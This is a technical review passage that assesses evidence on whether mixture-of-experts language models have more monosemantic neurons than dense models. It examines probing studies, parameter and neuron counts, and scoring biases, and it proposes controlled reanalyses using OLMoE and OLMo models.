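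With two seeds per design, all three models predicted 97.8 percent of the bits correctly. The routers tracked the causes. The choice of experts carried 2.97 nats of information about the cause in the standard expert model and 3.01 in the other expert model, out of a possible ln 32 = 3.47. But only the model with separate outputs concentrated the causes in individual output coordinates.

Measuring hidden neurons might have produced a different result. If the router used its experts evenly and always sent each cause to the same four experts, each expert would handle only four of the 32 causes. A neuron inside an expert could then look far more selective than a neuron in a dense model, while the sum of the experts' outputs remained mixed.

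In a related test, the strength of the load-balancing loss affected what the router learned. In a Mixture of Wide Experts model with 16 groups of inputs, the router's choices carried 0.01 nats of information about the group without balancing, 1.56 with light balancing, and 0.31 with the heaviest balancing. The model reproduced about 97 percent of inputs exactly in the first two cases and 95 percent in the third. If a comparison finds no routing effect, that could therefore be because the router did not learn useful groups, even if the model performed well.

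#### The unused control

Mankash and colleagues trained a dense model that could have shown what extra neurons do without routing. In a ten-layer pilot, the Mixture of Wide Experts model had 162.5 million parameters and 6,144 neurons per layer. One dense control had the same number of parameters and 4,355 neurons per layer, almost ten times as many as the dense model matched on computation. They reported only this control's training loss, which was 2.828 after half as many tokens as the expert model, whose loss was 2.961. Describing the control's coordinates and hidden neurons would require no new training if the checkpoint still exists, but a fair test would also need equal training tokens.

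Their demonstrations of practical use compare only the dense model and Mixture of Wide Experts. To steer each model towards refusing dangerous requests, they stored seven coordinate values from one refusal and added them during later requests. This changed the next word to a refusal in all 100 test cases for Mixture of Wide Experts and had no effect on the dense model. Without a standard expert model or a larger dense one, we cannot tell whether routing, separate outputs or size was responsible.

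### Whether the expert model learns fewer features

The width explanation assumes that the models being compared represent about the same number of features. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used a crosscoder to compare a dense model and an expert model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters. Both were trained twice on the same billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs two models' activity from one set of features. Each feature has a separate output direction for each model, and the relative lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature.

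The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 that belonged mainly to the dense model, and 910 that belonged mainly to the expert model. If these counts are right, the expert model learned fewer features despite having more neurons, much as the toy expert models did. Its neurons could then be less polysemantic partly because they have fewer features to represent.

The counts are uncertain because crosscoders work best on closely related models, such as a model before and after further training. Chaudhari and colleagues had to change the usual settings to get a usable result, and some features classed as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models. They also conclude that the expert model's features are more specialized, but features found mainly in that model were active more often than shared ones, which is more typical of general features. Features found mainly in the dense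 model were active less often than shared ones. They did not inspect what the features meant. A dense model with more neurons would be needed to show whether routing changed the number of features.

### Comparisons with equal total size

Park and colleagues trained Monet and dense models at three sizes, from about 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. The dense models have 7 to 9 percent fewer parameters in total than Monet, so the two are close to matched in total size. Each Monet layer has 262,144 experts but far fewer neurons. In the HD version, the layer stores 512 blocks of neurons and 512 output matrices, and every combination of a block and a matrix counts as an expert, so each block belongs to 512 experts.

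The better version of Monet had an average score 0.006 to 0.010 below the dense models on eight benchmarks, tested without worked examples. The evidence that its experts are monosemantic consists of selected examples. One expert, labelled "chemical compounds", was strongly active on sulphur dioxide and other chemicals, but also on "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which look like the names of product recipes. Without the same inspection of the dense models' neurons, these examples do not show that routing reduced polysemanticity.

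*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) holds even more constant. Each layer takes a weighted average of its experts' matrices, with weights that depend on the token. It stores the matrices in a compressed form, so a layer with 256 experts needs no more parameters or computation than a dense one. The averaging happens before the activation function, so adding experts does not add neurons. GPT-2 models of this kind reached losses of 2.886 and 2.893 with two forms of compression, compared with 2.876 for a dense model of equal size.

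These models would be good candidates for a neuron-level test, but their routing is different. The router changes each neuron's weights from one token to the next instead of switching neurons off. Oldfield and colleagues judged specialization in the language model only from text examples that activated individual experts.

They measured the polysemanticity of experts in image models that they fine-tuned with 32 to 1,024 experts. They removed one expert at a time and recorded the share of accuracy lost on each of 1,000 image classes. Removing an ideal expert would cause a complete loss on one class and none on the others, and the polysemanticity score was the distance from that pattern. The average score fell steadily as the number of experts grew.

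The same trend can appear if removing each expert has a smaller effect. An expert whose removal destroys accuracy on five classes has a distance of √4 = 2 from the ideal, while one whose removal changes almost nothing has a distance of about 1. As the number of experts grows and each contributes less, the average can fall towards 1 without any of them becoming more specialized. The test also scored whole experts and had no dense neurons for comparison.

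Ternovtsii and Bilak, whose experts each have one neuron, come closest to scoring individual neurons. They inspected the words that each neuron promotes, then blocked single neurons and measured the effect on the output. Blocking one neuron associated with words about time reduced the probability of such words by 33.7 percent, and also blocking up to 99 similar neurons made almost no further difference. Blocking random neurons had no effect.

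This is good evidence that the first neuron matters for words about time, but the random control is weak. The router picks 12 of 1,024 neurons for each token, so a random neuron has about a 1 percent chance of being in use. Blocking an unused neuron cannot change anything. A fairer control would block another neuron that the router had picked for the same text. Repeating the test on the dense model of nearly equal width would show whether such concentrated effects require a router.

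## Tests on released language models

Earlier comparisons used models trained for the purpose, but Herbst and colleagues tested six expert models and six dense ones that developers had already released. They found that single neurons in the expert models predicted nearly every concept better than single neurons in the dense models did. They give two arguments that the cause is routing, not size.

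### Twelve models and 58 concepts

The concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX such as superscripts and denominators, 20 elements of code such as loops and function calls, and 10 properties of text such as "all capitals". For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They trained k-sparse probes, each using between 1 and 64 neurons, on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest.

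In the dense models, they trained a probe on every layer and reported the layer with the highest F1. In the expert models, they trained a probe on every expert in every layer, using only the tokens the router sent to that expert, and reported the best one. They repeated the search for each concept and each number of neurons.

They paired the models by active parameters. The neuron counts below follow from the layer sizes they list.

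| Expert model | Dense model | Neurons per layer, expert | Neurons per layer, dense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-1B | 65,536 | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-4B | 98,304 | 9,728 | 10.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Llama-3.2-3B | 99,840 | 8,192 | 12.2 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 101,376 | 8,192 | 12.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Ministral-3-3B | 92,160 | 9,216 | 10.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | pythia-12b | 114,688 | 20,480 | 5.6 |

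The gap between the expert and dense models was largest when the probe could use only one neuron. The expert models often scored close to 1 with that single neuron, while the dense models needed more neurons to reach similar scores. Scores also varied less from concept to concept in the expert models. The expert models scored higher in all four categories of concept.

Only the OLMo and Qwen3 pairs contain two models from the same family. The models in the last pair also differ in activation function, since pythia-12b uses plain GELU neurons and Mixtral uses gated ones. The confidence intervals in the paper's charts reflect variation between concepts, so they do not show how much a model's scores would change if its developer retrained it.

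The test can also miss polysemanticity in both kinds of model. Herbst and colleagues took the LaTeX tokens from scientific papers and the code tokens from GitHub. A neuron that fires on both denominators and cooking recipes would pass as a denominator detector, because the test for denominators includes no recipes.

### Equal parameters, unequal neurons

Expert models might score higher simply because they have more parameters in total, so Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B, which has the same total. OLMoE scored clearly higher, even though OLMo-7B uses about five times as many parameters on each token. Herbst and colleagues call this strong evidence that sparse routing "rather than raw capacity" is the main reason for the difference.

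The Allen Institute for AI developed all three OLMo models and published unusually detailed reports on them. The table combines the layer sizes in Herbst and colleagues' paper with figures from *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) and *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024).

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion |
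| Active parameters | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Layers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Residual width | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Total neurons per layer | 65,536 | 8,192 | 11,008 |
| Active neurons per layer | 8,192 | 8,192 | 11,008 |
| Neurons in all layers | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 352,256 |
| Training tokens | 5.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 2.46 trillion |

OLMoE has about six times as many neurons per layer as OLMo-7B and three times as many overall, partly because OLMo-7B's residual width is twice as large, so each of its neurons takes 12,288 weights instead of 6,144. OLMo-7B also uses more parameters for attention, which leaves 4.3 billion for its neurons, compared with 6.4 billion in OLMoE. The comparison shows that total parameters alone do not determine the scores. It does not test whether the extra neurons explain the difference, because that explanation also predicts that OLMoE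 should score better.

OLMo-1B has the same residual width, depth and number of active neurons per layer as OLMoE, so the two models form the cleanest matched-active pair in the study. But OLMoE has eight times as many neurons in total, and the pair doesn't control for that difference. Controlling for it would require a dense model with 16 layers, a residual width of 2,048 and 65,536 neurons per layer, which the Allen Institute has not released.

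#### Differences in training

OLMoE trained on about twice as many tokens as OLMo-7B, but each neuron in its experts learned from fewer. If the router used the experts evenly, each of these neurons learned from about 640 billion tokens, roughly a quarter as many as a neuron in OLMo-7B.

The training text also differed. OLMoE's training data included scientific papers in LaTeX and mathematical web pages. Groeneveld and colleagues list neither as a source for Dolma, the dataset they used for the first OLMo models. Code made up about 13 percent of Dolma but only 2.5 percent of OLMoE's data. More than half of the 58 concepts tested concern LaTeX or code, so these differences could affect the models' scores.

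Herbst and colleagues do not specify which OLMo release they tested, and the size of this difference depends on the release. A later one, from July 2024, used a version of Dolma that did include LaTeX papers. Either way, exposure to LaTeX does not easily explain OLMoE's lead on parts of speech and ordinary text.

Muennighoff and colleagues also changed the model's normalization, its initialization, and a setting of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, changing the learning rate and initial biases altered the number of monosemantic neurons. Similar effects in OLMoE would look like effects of routing.

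Differences in ability are less of a concern when OLMoE is compared with OLMo-7B, which has the same total number of parameters, than with OLMo-1B, which has the same number of active neurons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent, Muennighoff and colleagues measured 54.1 percent for OLMoE, 54.9 percent for the July release of OLMo-7B, and 32.1 percent for OLMo-1B.

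#### Another study of the same pair

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared OLMoE and OLMo-7B by measuring how much each neuron raised the probability of a correct answer, such as the capital of a country. When they removed the most important 1 percent of feed-forward neurons, the share of questions with the correct answer among the model's top ten guesses fell by about 35 percent in OLMoE and 96 percent in OLMo-7B. They concluded that sparsity leads a model to store knowledge in a more distributed way.

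Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in training data could be a confound, but the difference in neuron count is another. A model with three times as many neurons has more room for copies of the same feature, which would make it more robust even if its neurons were no less polysemantic.

### Sparser routing and higher scores

Herbst and colleagues also grouped their six expert models into four levels by active fraction and found that scores rose as the fraction fell. In the table, the active fraction counts shared experts as active, which reproduces the four levels in their chart. The last column assumes that every layer has experts, so its values are upper limits.

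| Expert model | Active fraction | Total neurons per layer | Neurons per expert | Experts in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 98,304 | 768 | 6,144 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.08 | 99,840 | 1,536 | 3,055 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.12 | 101,376 | 1,536 | 1,848 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.12 | 65,536 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.12 | 92,160 | 2,880 | 768 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 114,688 | 14,336 | 256 |

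The comparison between Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B is better evidence for routing than the OLMo comparison. Mixtral has more neurons per layer than any other model in the table, yet it scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the number of neurons per layer were all that mattered, Mixtral should have scored highest.

This point is weaker for Qwen3 if neurons are counted across all layers, because Qwen3 then has 4.7 million and Mixtral has 3.7 million. The point still holds for the three models with an active fraction of 0.12, which have fewer neurons than Mixtral by either count, yet the reported trend places them above Mixtral as a group. Something other than the number of neurons must therefore affect the scores.

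Routing could explain that, but the models differ in many other ways, including residual width, which is 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 4,096 in Mixtral. These widths are consistent with the models' sizes. Each neuron has three weights per residual dimension, so neurons account for about 29 billion of Qwen3's 30 billion parameters and 45 billion of Mixtral's 47 billion.

A wider residual vector can carry more features, so the number of neurons per residual dimension may be a better indicator of crowding than the number per layer. Qwen3 has 48, OLMoE has 32 and Mixtral has 28. The three models rank in the same order by this ratio as by active fraction, so a version of the width explanation remains possible.

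Expert size differs even more. One Mixtral expert has as many neurons as 18 Qwen3 experts, so Mixtral's router can only divide tokens coarsely. The two models also come from different developers and years. Groeneveld and colleagues note that Mixtral's developer released the weights with only a brief report, and Muennighoff and colleagues write that Mixtral reportedly began as a trained dense model. In Yang and colleagues' chess study, starting an expert model from dense weights had a large effect on its scores.

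Herbst and colleagues also loaded Mixtral's weights at 8-bit precision and the other models' weights at 16-bit. The extra rounding probably made little difference, but testing Qwen3 at 8-bit would be a way to check this.

Three of the four levels contain only one model, so a peculiarity of Qwen3, GLM or Mixtral could shift the result for its whole level. The trend is also small in absolute terms, since the chart covers only F1 scores from 0.90 to 1.

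Herbst and colleagues found a similar trend when they scored descriptions of whole experts in OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3. But OLMoE and ERNIE have almost the same active fraction, so the comparison is essentially between Qwen3 and two less sparse models.

### How the search and the filter affect the scores

The scoring method could produce much of this pattern even if the neurons were equally polysemantic. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE but the best of 32 layers in OLMo-7B. In the earlier example of best-of-many bias with these same two numbers, the best expert scored well above the best layer by chance alone.

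The same bias could also produce the trend with active fraction, because the number of experts searched falls steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. Sparser routing also gives each expert fewer test tokens. Of the 1,250 test tokens for a concept, the average expert receives about 312 in Mixtral and 78 in Qwen3. If every expert had a true accuracy of 0.80, the best measured accuracy would be about 0.86 among Mixtral's 256 experts and 0.95 among Qwen3's 6,144.

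This calculation assumes that the experts' scores are independent, that routing is even, and that the best expert is chosen and scored on the same tokens. The last assumption is probably correct, because Herbst and colleagues describe one training set and one test set for each probe, but no third set for choosing the expert.

OLMoE would have another advantage even with separate data. A one-neuron probe uses the neuron with the largest difference in average activation, which is not always the one that best predicts the concept. The method picks one such neuron in a dense layer but 64 in an OLMoE layer, one for each expert. OLMo-7B could have an equally good neuron that the method never tests.

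Filtering the tokens can also inflate F1, because always answering yes scores higher when the router sends an expert a larger share of tokens that show the concept. Choosing the expert with the highest F1 also favours experts with such samples.

A high concept share would raise the scores at every number of neurons, most of all where they would otherwise be low. The scores would then form a nearly flat line close to 1, with the largest lead over the dense model at one neuron. Herbst and colleagues interpret that pattern as a sign of monosemantic neurons. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the share of positive tokens for each winning expert, which the paper does not report.

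Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a "coarse filter". They deliberately excluded tokens that were not routed to an expert, to measure how the expert represents the inputs it processes. That aim is reasonable, but it requires testing the dense model on equally filtered tokens.

Another of their charts shows how many experts in a layer score within 95 percent of the best one. In every model except Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer, the counts reach about 30 or more. The high scores are therefore less likely to come from a single lucky expert. The counts could mean that many experts have good neurons for the same concept, or that many experts have lopsided samples.

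Filtering probably doesn't account for the whole gap. In Yang and colleagues' chess study, which scored neurons on all tokens, a standard expert model still scored better than the dense one. It is unknown how much of the gap in released models would remain if their neurons were scored this way.

### Revisions and released code

Herbst and colleagues made more cautious causal claims in the version of their paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning than in the preprint. In the preprint, they described the reduced polysemanticity as "a direct result of architectural sparsity". In the conference version, they said that sparsity explains the result better than "total parameter count alone". They also stopped calling the trend a "direct function" of routing sparsity and called it a "systematic relationship" instead.

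The experiments behind these claims did not change in the conference version, which includes the same 12 models and still uses OLMo-7B as the control for size. That version does not compare total neurons, correct for the number of experts searched or report concept shares, so the concerns about neuron counts and scoring remain.

The paper appears to have no public reviews. The closest independent check is by Lasy and colleagues, who studied gpt-oss-20b, one of the same models, but examined whole experts instead of neurons.

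Readers can check the neuron results using the project's code repository, *MoE_analysis* by jerryy33, which contains the probing results for all 12 models and the scripts and instructions for reproducing each figure. Most of the experiments with the smaller models run on two consumer graphics cards.

### Which reanalyses would help most

The most useful first step would be to repeat the comparison between OLMoE and OLMo-1B using the same test for both. The experimenter would randomly divide the neurons in each OLMo-1B layer into eight blocks of 1,024, the size of one OLMoE expert. Each expert would then be paired with one block from the same layer of OLMo-1B, and each block would be paired with eight experts.

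The experimenter would test each block on exactly the tokens that the router sent to its partner expert. Both models would then have 1,024 candidates, the same number of test tokens per candidate and the same share of positive tokens. This works as long as the two models split text into the same tokens. Choosing the best candidate using text separate from the test text would remove the remaining bias from chance.

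If OLMoE's lead disappeared, the published gap would mostly be a product of the scoring method. If the lead remained, it would be a real difference between the models, but OLMoE's eightfold larger number of neurons could still explain it. Repeating the search with eight randomly chosen experts per OLMoE layer would show how much of the lead comes from having more neurons to search, but it would not remove any effect the extra neurons had during training.

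A second reanalysis could test the trend with active fraction inside one model. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to the eight experts with the highest router scores. An experimenter could compute each expert's F1 only on tokens for which it ranked in the top two, then the top four, then the top eight. The model's weights and activations would be the same each time, so if F1 rose as the cutoff got stricter, filtering alone would be enough to produce a trend like the published one. Stricter cutoffs leave fewer tokens, so the experimenter would need to use the same number of test tokens for each cutoff.

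Neither reanalysis can separate the effect of routing from that of extra neurons, because that requires a wide dense control. While designing OLMoE, however, Muennighoff and colleagues trained two of the models such an experiment needs, a dense model and an expert model with the same number of active parameters, on 130 billion tokens. The dense model had 8,192 neurons per layer, and the expert model had 64 experts per layer with 1,024 neurons each. They shared all other settings except those specific to expert models. Probing these two models would avoid the differences in data and training that complicate the comparison of the released models.

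The Allen Institute also trained expert models with 8, 32 and 64 experts per layer, all with the same total and active parameters and one eighth of the experts active. Probing these models would show whether smaller experts alone raise the scores. None of them is on the institute's list of released artifacts, so it would have to share the checkpoints or someone would have to retrain them.

The comparison lacks a dense model with 65,536 neurons per layer, trained on the same 130 billion tokens. Training one would take roughly 5 × 10²¹ operations, assuming about six operations per active parameter per token. That is about five times the compute for either model in the matched pair, but less than a fifth of the 3 × 10²² operations that Muennighoff and colleagues estimate for OLMoE.
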